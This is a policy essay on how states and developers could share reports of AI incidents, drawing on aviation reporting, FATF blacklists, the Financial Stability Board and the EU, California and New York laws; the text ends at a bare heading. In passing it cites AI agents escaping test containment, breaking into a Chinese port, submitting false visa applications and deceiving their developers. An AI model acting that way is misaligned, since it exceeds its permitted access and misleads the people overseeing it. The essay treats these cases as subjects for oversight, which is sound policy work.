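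The American railway regulator copied this arrangement, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought the scheme ineffective. So confidentiality is not sufficient, even with the same trusted agency running the scheme. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Competition may discourage developers from sharing technical details, failures can occur in almost any sector, and the industry has virtually no labour unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

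### A scheme for Washington and Beijing

An undated policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, applies the same principles to two rival states. Each government would report an incident to the other if an AI system caused any of the following:

- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses above $200,000
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour

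The report would go through existing secure contact points within 48 hours of the incident. It would briefly summarize the failure, its impact, whether anyone had contained it, and what would happen next, with a model card (a standard description of the AI model) attached. A joint working group of developers from both countries would review the reports. The memo recommends making the scheme voluntary, confidential and non-punitive because the two countries trust each other so little.

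This would settle much of what the September announcements left open, but the details need work. In the case of the test agent in the Chinese port, for example, the two sides could argue about whether a harmless breach was serious and whether an hour was long enough. Near misses fall outside the triggers, while a fairly small fraud could meet the financial one. The reporting period also starts at the incident instead of its discovery. A 48-hour limit would have expired long before Anthropic knew that its model had submitted false visa applications.

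A government also needs to hear from its own companies before it can report anything. According to the memo, neither country has a national system for AI incidents. Wei and Heim, however, note that a Chinese regulation of August 2023 requires providers of generative AI to set up channels for users' complaints and to report illegal content to the government. That gives Beijing a reporting line from its developers, though illegal content is a very different problem from an agent that breaks into a port.

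### Talking before a crisis

Some proposals focus less on incident reports than on the officials who would send and receive them. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue in which officials would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. It would be modelled on an existing agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude from earlier dialogues that Washington and Beijing can keep talking when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* similarly favours starting with information sharing that requires little of either side and building up to closer cooperation.

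The benefit would come mostly in the first hours of an incident. Xiao warns that a government may have little time or information to tell a technical failure from an attack, especially when it already distrusts the other side. An official who has dealt with the same counterpart for two years can judge an awkward explanation better than one hearing from a stranger. Xiao also notes that companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the authority to act, and suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

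In the Lawfare article *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) called for a line between the two governments more than two years before they announced one. Ruhl recalls that Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them how slow ordinary diplomatic messages were. Setting up a line in advance takes little effort compared with going through a crisis without one. But officials who meet every month can still fail to disclose the most important incident.

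### When a report costs more than it brings in

The two-by-two table leaves out the option of sending nothing, which every state has. Choosing between forms is easy once a state has decided to report, but a state that reports may lose customers, reveal secrets or face a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to others. The view is weakest on this point. Guzman and Meyer themselves point out that states may believe they are in a coordination game when they are really in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does. For this reason, critics expect guidance to produce only shallow cooperation.

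Supporters reply that confidentiality can reduce the harm a party suffers by reporting, and that the party will report if its own gain exceeds the harm that remains. In the port case, where silence could lead China to suspect an attack, a promise to keep the report private might be enough to persuade the party to report. The promise would matter much less for a near miss that outsiders were never likely to discover, because the developer gains almost nothing by revealing it, and even a small risk of a leak is a reason to keep quiet. The railway companies that withdrew similarly complained that they saw too little benefit.

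Confidentiality is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. A pilot's report is one of two million, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced agents, so a useful technical description could easily reveal which company sent it. When one government reports to another, the recipient always knows who sent the report and may be the party the sender wants to keep it from. American law can stop the FAA from using a pilot's report against the pilot, but no court can stop China or the United States from studying the other's failures for military advantage. Supporters' best answer is to keep the first report short. A government can say that an agent escaped, which systems it reached and whether it is still running, and explain later how it escaped.

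## The view that guidance without enforcement brings only shallow cooperation

If governments can safely share only a short first report, a sceptic will say they share it because doing so demands so little of them. On this view, states and developers follow voluntary advice while it roughly matches what they would have done anyway, and stop once they would gain more from silence. A high rate of compliance would then be poor evidence that the advice works. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), replying to Chayes and Chayes and others who preferred managing lapses to punishing them.

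### Why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement

Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with their agreements and that punishment is rare, but they dispute that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. States choose what they sign and rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that the agreements require little. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who wants to show that cuts to music education did no harm. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

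Downs and colleagues look at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when the agreement was signed or from the trend just before.

Their model has two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut, but each does better still by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. What deters cheating is the prospect that the other country will abandon the deal for a while. In a simple version, let *b* be what a country gains in each period when both keep the deal, and *g* the extra it gains in the period when it cheats. If the punishment lasts *T* periods, and neither country gains anything from the deal in that time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

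*g* ≤ *b*(δ + δ² + … + δ^*T*)

where δ is the value today of one unit of gain in the next period. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. Two periods of punishment are then enough if *g* is at most about 1.85 times *b*, and permanent punishment is enough if *g* is at most 19 times *b*. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation *g* grows faster than the benefit *b*. In their example, a 5% tariff cut needs two periods of punishment, while even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. The exact numbers depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the pattern holds wherever temptation outgrows benefit.

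The punishment only has to harm the cheating state at least as much as the cheating benefited it. It doesn't have to be proportionate or come from an international court.

An arrangement for sharing reports of AI incidents has a similar structure, where *b* is the value of other parties' reports and *g* is what a party saves by hiding its own. Importers notice a higher tariff quickly, but a hidden incident may never come out, so the threatened punishment has to be heavier to have the same effect.

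### How good the evidence is

Some of the evidence comes from arms control, where good compliance with the American-Soviet agreements on strategic weapons is unsurprising because they required little change from either side. The first froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at a time when the United States was building none, and let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

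Downs and colleagues also dispute the example of the Montreal Protocol, which supporters of the managerial approach often cite. Most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and they quote an analysis that found the treaty codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make. This argument is more convincing for the original target of halving consumption than for the complete phase-out that states agreed on three years later.

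Trade is a better test because the rules became stricter over time. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members used formal sanctions only once. When governments agreed on deeper liberalisation in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings take effect unless every member objects. This fits the model, in which deeper cooperation comes with stronger enforcement.

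Oil tankers are the most useful case for AI. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. The 1978 rules instead required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. A port could detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. But a tank is also much easier to check than a discharge in the open ocean, so it is unclear from this case how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from easier checking. Likewise, it is hard to check whether an AI developer has reported every incident, but an inspector can check whether it keeps tamper-proof logs.

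Visibility alone did not secure compliance with the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

Downs and colleagues chose these cases as counterexamples and say that they are not typical. They also acknowledge some cases that are hard for their argument to explain, such as the START treaty, which cut strategic warheads by about 40% without provisions for enforcement. They answer that the Soviet Union was changing so much that nobody can tell what it would have done without the treaty. That may be true, but a critic could use the same reasoning to dismiss almost any well-kept agreement as shallow in hindsight. The argument can be tested only if the critic specifies in advance what states would do without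 the agreement.

They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They defend their view by arguing that governments know little about how to cause such changes deliberately, and rather more about penalties.

Penalties have limits. Chayes and Chayes objected that sanctions work mainly against weak countries, and Ronald Mitchell, who studied the tanker case, warned that retaliation can hurt parties that kept the rules. Sanctions also do not give a government the means to comply, such as an incident response team. The UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 such teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in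 *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, argue that compliance with environmental rules improves more when governments appeal both to consequences and to a sense of what is appropriate. That seems a sensible reading of the tanker case too.

### Reporting duties from cheap to costly

The argument is more useful when applied separately to each thing that guidance might ask for. The table ranks five reporting duties by their likely burden on the sender. The last column gives the compliance that someone who accepts Downs and colleagues' argument should expect without enforcement.

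| What the sender reports | What the report may cost | What silence risks | Expected compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard form on an event already in the news | Staff time | Looking evasive | High |
| Technical details for a victim who has found the breach | Evidence for a lawsuit | A worse dispute with the victim | Fair |
| A near miss that no outsider knows about | A leak | Almost nothing | Patchy, even with confidentiality |
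| A prompt warning to a foreign victim who has noticed nothing | Compensation, an investigation, lost contracts | Later exposure | Low |
| Immediate notice to a rival state of a failure that reveals a secret capability | A commercial or military lead | Later exposure, perhaps suspicion of an attack | Very low |

Voluntary compliance should therefore be dependable for the first duty, weaken for the second and third, and mostly stop before the fourth. The OECD's form covers the first kind of report. The American practices of October 2026 extend to the fourth, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would be most valuable for the fifth.

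The order is not rigid. In the case of the test agent in the Chinese port, a quick call could spare the United States an accusation of attack, so even an embarrassing notice might be worth giving. For near misses, aviation's heavily used confidential reporting scheme is a strong counterexample. But reporting appeals to pilots partly because the Federal Aviation Administration can punish them and a report gives them some protection.

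The ranking also suggests how to test the view. A steady flow of early warnings about failures that nobody else had noticed would be strong evidence against it, provided that no law or threat had prompted them. Even thousands of completed forms about events already reported in the newspapers would show very little.

### Proposals for stronger oversight

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the body would keep a registry of significant security incidents and set industry-wide containment standards, which are rules for keeping a model under test away from outside systems. The scientists want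 developers to isolate advanced models from external networks at first and to accept independent oversight. They argued that voluntary industry commitments, like those six companies had made in the White House accord, were not enough.

Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, adds that under the letter's proposal developers would report every security incident involving a containment failure, and that the reports would eventually become public. These would include many failures that harmed nobody and that no outsider had noticed, which developers are least likely to report voluntarily. A registry alone could not obtain these reports. The body would need access to developers' logs, or governments willing to penalise companies that failed to report. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a "technology stability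 board" that would regulate testing and the release of models as well as provide for incident reporting.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. Reuters reports that he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. The two sides are closer on the incidents than this suggests, since the letter called some of them "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. An engineering explanation also does not settle whether reporting should be compulsory, since aviation regulators investigate many ordinary engineering failures. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, doubted the need for new rules for a different reason, saying that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient for rogue systems.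 But the Act is binding law, so her argument does little to support relying on voluntary cooperation.

Specialists had discussed similar ideas ten months earlier at the Athens Roundtable, which despite its name met in London in December 2025. One closed session brought together 36 experts from 12 countries, some of them from AI companies and national safety institutes. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* sets out ideas that gained notable support there, though not consensus:

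- Governments should make reports of severe incidents mandatory and keep voluntary channels for near misses.
- Developers should have to show that they can respond to an incident before they release a high-risk system.
- Legislators should consider strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of negligence, for serious incidents where fault is too hard to establish.
- The law should void non-disclosure agreements that stop employees from reporting AI hazards to the authorities.

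A parallel session explored enforceable "red lines", limits on AI uses and behaviour that no developer may cross. These would be hard to enforce without incident reports, which would supply evidence that a system had crossed a line or was getting close. The Future Society observes that without enforcement, reporting duties may document incidents faster but not prevent them.

The participants also identified the practical difficulty that national AI safety institutes have the best technical knowledge but no power to compel companies, while regulators have that power but often lack the knowledge. Companies give the institutes early access to models partly because the institutes cannot compel them. The Future Society recommends keeping the two roles separate and creating formal links between them. This would protect the institutes' relations with companies only if the companies trusted that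 candid conversations would not be used as evidence.

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another.

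Gill had explained three days earlier that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", even though oversight sounds like enforcement. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. If it stays non-binding, Downs and colleagues would expect governments to adopt the parts that suit them. Independent evaluators could still help by finding incidents that developers had missed or concealed, but developers could refuse them access unless national law required it.

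### Whether penalties drive incidents underground

Supporters of voluntary reporting reasonably reply that people hide what others will punish. The Future Society also notes the worry that punitive regimes discourage disclosure altogether. It warns that mandatory schemes can produce poor reports written only to satisfy a rule, and that purely voluntary ones miss serious harms.

The objection is right when a developer expects to lose less by hiding an incident than by reporting it. Suppose outsiders have a one-in-four chance of discovering an incident, a report would cost the developer $1 million in lost business, and the law imposes a $2 million fine for the incident itself. Reporting costs $3 million for certain, while silence costs $500,000 on average, so the developer stays silent. No fine for the incident can make reporting cheaper, and raising the fine widens the gap, because a developer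 that reports always pays it and one that stays silent pays it only a quarter of the time.

But a government can instead fine companies for concealing incidents. If the original $2 million fine stays in place, the additional penalty for concealment has to exceed $10 million for reporting to cost a company less than concealment. If the regulator waives the original fine for companies that report promptly, the additional penalty only has to exceed $2 million. Australia is planning similar protection for those who report promptly. The chance of discovery matters just as much. If it falls to one in twenty, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $18 million even with the waiver. Auditors, protected whistleblowers and secure logs make discovery more likely, so a smaller penalty is enough.

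This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Victims will want compensation whether or not the developer came forward, and the prospect of paying it gives developers another reason to stay silent. A company may also avoid the penalty for concealment by not looking for incidents. The law would therefore have to require monitoring and logs as well, much as the tanker rules required ballast tanks. Rechtschaffen (2000) reached the compatible conclusion that compliance with American environmental law suffers without meaningful sanctions, and that mandatory disclosure works best as an addition to enforcement.

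The reply is much weaker for cooperation between states, because no regulator can fine the US or Chinese government for concealing an incident. One government could promise not to retaliate over incidents that the other reports promptly, but that promise would also be voluntary, and it would be hard to keep if the incident had shut down a port.

### What happens if the main AI powers stay out

A strict treaty also has to attract members. Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of willing states may achieve more than a large one, because it can set demanding rules and enforce them. They say they don't know whether states have to choose between depth and wide membership. They add that leaders who favour a rule may still keep its penalties low because they expect to want to break it themselves one day. A government that hosts major AI developers could well expect that it will one day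 want to keep a failure in a military system secret.

If the United States and China stay out, a small group loses the two governments best placed to hear first about AI incidents from most of the leading developers. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that either had committed to Guterres's proposal, and noted that neither had supported earlier central safety initiatives. Adding penalties would hardly make the proposal more attractive to them. A weak arrangement that includes both might produce more early warnings than a strict one without them, which is a serious reason to accept shallow cooperation for a while.

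States other than the United States and China can also put the duty on companies that want to sell to them. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call by then. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted sales to be conditional on the buyer being able to cut off a model in an emergency, and agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country. Barbados has little bargaining power on its own, but a large group of customers could require what the developers' own governments have left voluntary.

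## The view that guidance works when others enforce it

Macron's and Mottley's proposals are based on the third view of expert guidance, that it works when others enforce it. A legislature can copy the guidance into law, a regulator can fine companies that fall short of it, an insurer can raise their premiums, and a customer can buy elsewhere. People who hold this view can accept much of the sceptics' argument, because they too think compliance depends largely on penalties. They disagree with the sceptics about where the penalties have to come from. A treaty with sanctions may take many years to negotiate, while most governments can already fine companies that operate on their territory.

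The best-studied case is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which issues non-binding standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that international banks enforce these standards by moving resources away from countries that FATF publicly lists as falling short. If that is right, FATF has changed criminal law in much of the world, even though it is small and has no power to punish countries itself.

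### From a recommendation to a bank's risk score

According to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022), a review of Morse's later book on FATF, the G7 governments created the body in 1989, at first to fight drug money. It started with 16 members and issued 40 recommendations the following year. FATF is not based on a treaty. In 2022 it had 39 members and a secretariat of 65 people in Paris. Nine regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 economies, most of which are not FATF members.

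In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse explained how the system works. Governments first write the recommendations into national law. Know-your-customer rules, for example, require banks to verify who a customer is, understand the purpose of the business, and look harder at riskier clients. National regulators punish banks that fail to do this. Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches, and fines for failures of this kind totaled nearly $2 billion in 2021.

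Officials from other member states then examine each country in a "mutual evaluation". They rate how closely its laws follow each recommendation, on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant, and separately rate how well the laws work. A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for listing. If it doesn't improve enough in the time it is given, FATF publishes its name. Most go on the "grey list" of jurisdictions that have promised to fix their deficiencies while FATF monitors them. Those that do not cooperate go on the "black list".

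FATF does not ask banks to stop dealing with grey-listed countries. But banks know that regulators may fine them for missing a risky customer, and nobody has told them exactly what counts as one. A public list from a credible body is easy to add to a risk model. Payments to and from a listed country then take longer and cost more, and some foreign banks end their business there. The country's own banks lobby their government for stricter rules, which banks seldom do. Morse adds in the book, in a passage Zerden quotes, that a listed government can't lift this pressure by lobbying FATF, because the banks are acting on their own.

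FATF took about twenty years to arrive at this approach. According to *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020), its members could not at first agree even on a list of countries with good systems. They introduced a blacklist of 16 jurisdictions in 2000 and added eight more the next year. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund strongly criticised the process, and by 2006 the list was empty. The current lists date from 2010. Up to 2020, FATF had called for countermeasures against only Iran and North Korea. Case-Ruchala and Nance take the repeated redesigns as a sign that the lists were not working as members wanted.

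### What listing changed

Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted a strong law against terrorist financing. In 2009, none of the countries that FATF later listed had such a law, while about 20% of the countries it never listed did. Five years after being listed, almost every listed country had adopted one, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries over the same length of time. Morse estimates that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were much slower than some countries on the list. The quickest were those for which cross-border banking mattered most.

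These differences are so large that it's hard to believe listing played no part in them. It is less clear that the banks were responsible. Listing also gives a country an official account of its defects, embarrasses it publicly and subjects it to regular monitoring, and the country has to pass the law as part of getting off the list. FATF also threatened to suspend Turkey, one of Morse's examples. In the Philippines, lending by foreign banks barely changed when the country went on the grey list and dropped only later, particularly when FATF threatened a more serious listing.

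Statistical studies differ widely on whether banks withdraw money from listed countries. Morse found that listing reduced cross-border bank lending by around 15%. Case-Ruchala and Nance noticed that gaps in the data for control variables such as inflation had shrunk Morse's sample from 3,288 observations to 656, and the number of listed countries from 47 to 10. When they dropped the controls, which restored all 47 countries, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment (shares and bonds). A comparison without controls is fairly weak evidence that listing has no effect, but including the controls had made little difference in the smaller sample.

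The IMF published a larger estimate the next year. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, of which FATF grey-listed 28. In simplified form, their model is

*inflow* = α*d* + *controls* + *country effect* + *error*

where *d* is 1 from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it, and 0 otherwise. They had 2,842 candidate controls, far too many for an ordinary regression, so they used a machine-learning method called lasso to choose those that best predicted either capital inflows or listing itself. Their estimate of α was a fall of 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. A country that produces $100 billion of goods and services in a quarter would therefore receive about $7.6 billion less foreign capital per quarter around the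 time of listing. About a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in their data had a bigger quarterly drop than that during the global financial crisis.

The estimate calls for caution because only 0.7% of the observations involved a grey-listing, and because it ranged from 4.8% to 8.2% depending on how many quarters Kida and Paetzold counted as part of the event. Their simpler analysis of flows before and after listing also showed that flows recovered soon after the first sharp fall, and that money was leaving the country a few quarters before the announcement. Investors may have expected the listing, or the country may already have been in trouble.

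*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer study written for the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui also found a sudden drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points at the date of listing. Their figures are well below the IMF paper's, partly because they tried to separate the effect of the announcement from whatever banks had done in anticipation. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

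Listing probably reduces inflows, but nobody has established by how much. Banks can also use other sources, including many competing lists and companies that sell risk profiles of individual clients. But a finance minister who expects investors to leave may push a law through parliament even if they would have stayed, and officials say they fear the lists. Fear of a penalty can sustain compliance for a long time even if the penalty is smaller than people think, but it is less reliable than the penalty itself because governments could learn from listed countries that suffered little.

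### Compliance on paper

This evidence concerns whether countries passed laws. Zerden regrets that Morse's book does not examine whether the recommendations and the list have reduced money laundering or terrorist financing, a gap that Morse acknowledges. In the UCLA talk, Morse said that countries had fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after adopting a comprehensive law, but warned that these countries may have been taking other measures at the same time. There are no good data on money laundering. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested banks by posing as customers whose profiles should have aroused suspicion, and found that many were willing to do business anyway.

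FATF has responded by grading results as well as laws. It uses 11 "immediate outcomes", which have more weight in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025. Morse notes that there is no agreement on what an effective law looks like or how to measure its effectiveness. An expert body that graded AI developers would have the same trouble, because it could inspect their procedures and logs more easily than tell whether they had reported every incident.

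### Who pays

The countries with the least influence over FATF's standards seem to be harmed most by them. Morse says Caribbean countries that used to have four or five international banks now have one each, which makes it easier for that bank to charge more. Vanuatu and Nauru lost all their banking links for a time. Other financial regulation also contributed to the decline. Migrants' payments to their families go through the same checks as other payments. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40–70% of the lost inflows came back after a country left the list, possibly because a foreign bank that has closed a relationship has to pay to rebuild it.

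Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three places in the Global North on the lists: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Financial rules can also hurt people they were not meant to target. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, found that rules large economies imposed on banks after the 2008 crisis made it harder for exporters in weaker economies to finance their trade.

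Something similar could happen with AI if an expert body published a list of countries with poor incident reporting, and cloud providers and insurers used it in their risk models. A hospital in a listed country might then pay more for AI services, or lose access to them, even if no developer there had hidden anything. A list of developers would be fairer, since they are the ones with incidents to report.

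### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is a milder example. The G20 governments set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to monitor the global financial system and make recommendations. Its members are finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international bodies. It has been a legal entity, an association under Swiss law, since 2013, but its charter says that it creates no legal rights or obligations for members. The FSB's recommendations take effect when national authorities write them into their own rules.

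FSB members agree to let their peers review how they have carried out the standards. Some reviews look at one country and others compare many countries on a single topic. In October 2026, for example, the FSB published a comparison of the public funds that governments keep in reserve in case a bank fails. Because the reviews are public, officials from a finance ministry that has done nothing have to explain this to colleagues they will meet again. However, the FSB has no equivalent of the grey list and does not expect markets to react.

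The FSB's work on incident reports is closer to AI. A bank that operates in several countries may have to report one cyberattack to several regulators, each with its own form, while its staff are still responding to the attack. In April 2025 the FSB published a common format, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It covers operational failures in general as well as cyberattacks, so a bank could use it to report an outage that an AI agent caused. The bank gives basic details of the report and the incident, assesses the impact, and adds the causes and lessons when it closes the case. It can send a short first report and update it as it learns more. FIRE also has a machine-readable version. Each regulator decides how much of the format to adopt.

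As a reporting form, FIRE resembles the OECD's framework for AI incidents, but bank regulators already require incident reports and can penalise a bank that fails to file one. The FSB therefore only had to persuade regulators to ask the same questions. A common form also makes it easier for regulators to share reports with each other, although the format does not require them to.

The FSB has also started to advise on AI. In 2025 it urged financial authorities to monitor how far banks rely on a small number of AI suppliers. *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026), written ahead of the G20's October meeting in Bangkok, set out the FSB's work on AI and stablecoins (digital currencies meant to hold a steady value), according to the FSB's announcement. Such advice can reach AI developers only through their customers. A bank regulator can't fine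 OpenAI for hiding an incident, but it can tell banks to buy only from suppliers that commit by contract to report incidents promptly.

### Laws that could enforce guidance on AI

Three jurisdictions have passed laws that require developers of advanced AI to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and for the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers of the largest models. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

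| Law and start date | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Highest fine | Route to other governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (December 2027 or August 2028) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | Authority in the member state where it happened | Set nationally, generally up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | European Commission, then other member states |
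| EU, most capable general-purpose models (duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | The same kinds of harm | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None outside the EU |
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | US federal government only |
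| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | Largely as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |

The EU's AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents with general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote deadlines into a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's deadline for a first report is two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

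SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to explain in it how they incorporate national and international standards. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. The state may also designate federal guidance with equivalent reporting standards, which a developer can choose to follow instead of reporting to California. A developer that makes this choice and fails to meet the guidance violates state law. Guidance that federal experts wrote as advice could therefore carry a penalty of up to $1 million, with no change to the federal text.

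The size of the fine matters. Suppose again that outsiders have a one-in-four chance of discovering an unreported incident, and that the fine is the only cost of being caught. A $1 million fine then makes reporting worthwhile only if the report costs the developer less than $250,000. For a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the EU's ceiling of 3% is $600 million, which could outweigh reporting costs of up to $150 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and developers also care about their reputations, but a leading developer could easily regard the American fines as a minor expense.

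A bigger gap is in what the laws cover. The test agent that breaks into a Chinese port and does no damage would probably not trigger any of them. In California, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, although breaching a fundamental-rights law can be enough. Reporting therefore remains voluntary for most near misses, including many control incidents as the three US agencies define them.

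None of the four duties requires anyone to tell an affected government outside the jurisdiction. If an agent from a Californian company injured patients in Brazil, the company would report to California's government, which could tell the US federal government but has no duty to tell Brazil's. The EU does better among its own members, because a national authority has to notify the Commission of every serious incident with a high-risk system.

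But a state that wants to hear about foreign companies' failures can pass its own law. The AI Act requires American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe to report directly to European officials, so the EU doesn't have to ask their governments for a favour. This is the most promising feature of the third view for cooperation across borders, since it makes reporting a condition of doing business. Australia, which is planning its own law, could impose the same condition.

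### A technology stability board

National laws would leave each country with its own definitions and deadlines. Canada's government has proposed an international body that could make these more alike. In September 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, said it would make sense to create an AI safety board along similar lines. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, called it a "technology stability board". Solomon said the board would evaluate models before their release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He said safe and reliable AI "will require global regulation in the sense of model testing and ...".

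The board would go well beyond the FSB if it had the powers over release and incident reporting that Riehl also described, since the FSB doesn't test banks' products or decide whether banks may sell them. A board on the FSB's model would recommend tests and a common incident form, then review whether each member's regulators had adopted them. A board that could block a release would need member states to give it legal authority, or at least to promise that their own regulators would follow its verdicts. Solomon has not said which he means. The FSB-style board would be far easier to set up, and it might be enough for incident reports, provided that members already had laws like the EU's under which the common form could be used.

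Twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, supported a similar idea at the UN General Assembly. Their joint statement, quoted in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026), asked states to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution could have real powers or only be a place for states to meet. On the same day, Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI.

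By December Canada sounded more impatient, but the board still did not exist. Solomon told reporters on 3 December, "We need to set something up very quickly," according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Asked whether the board would definitely be created, he said only that Canada was working with its allies.

### Markets that a target can leave

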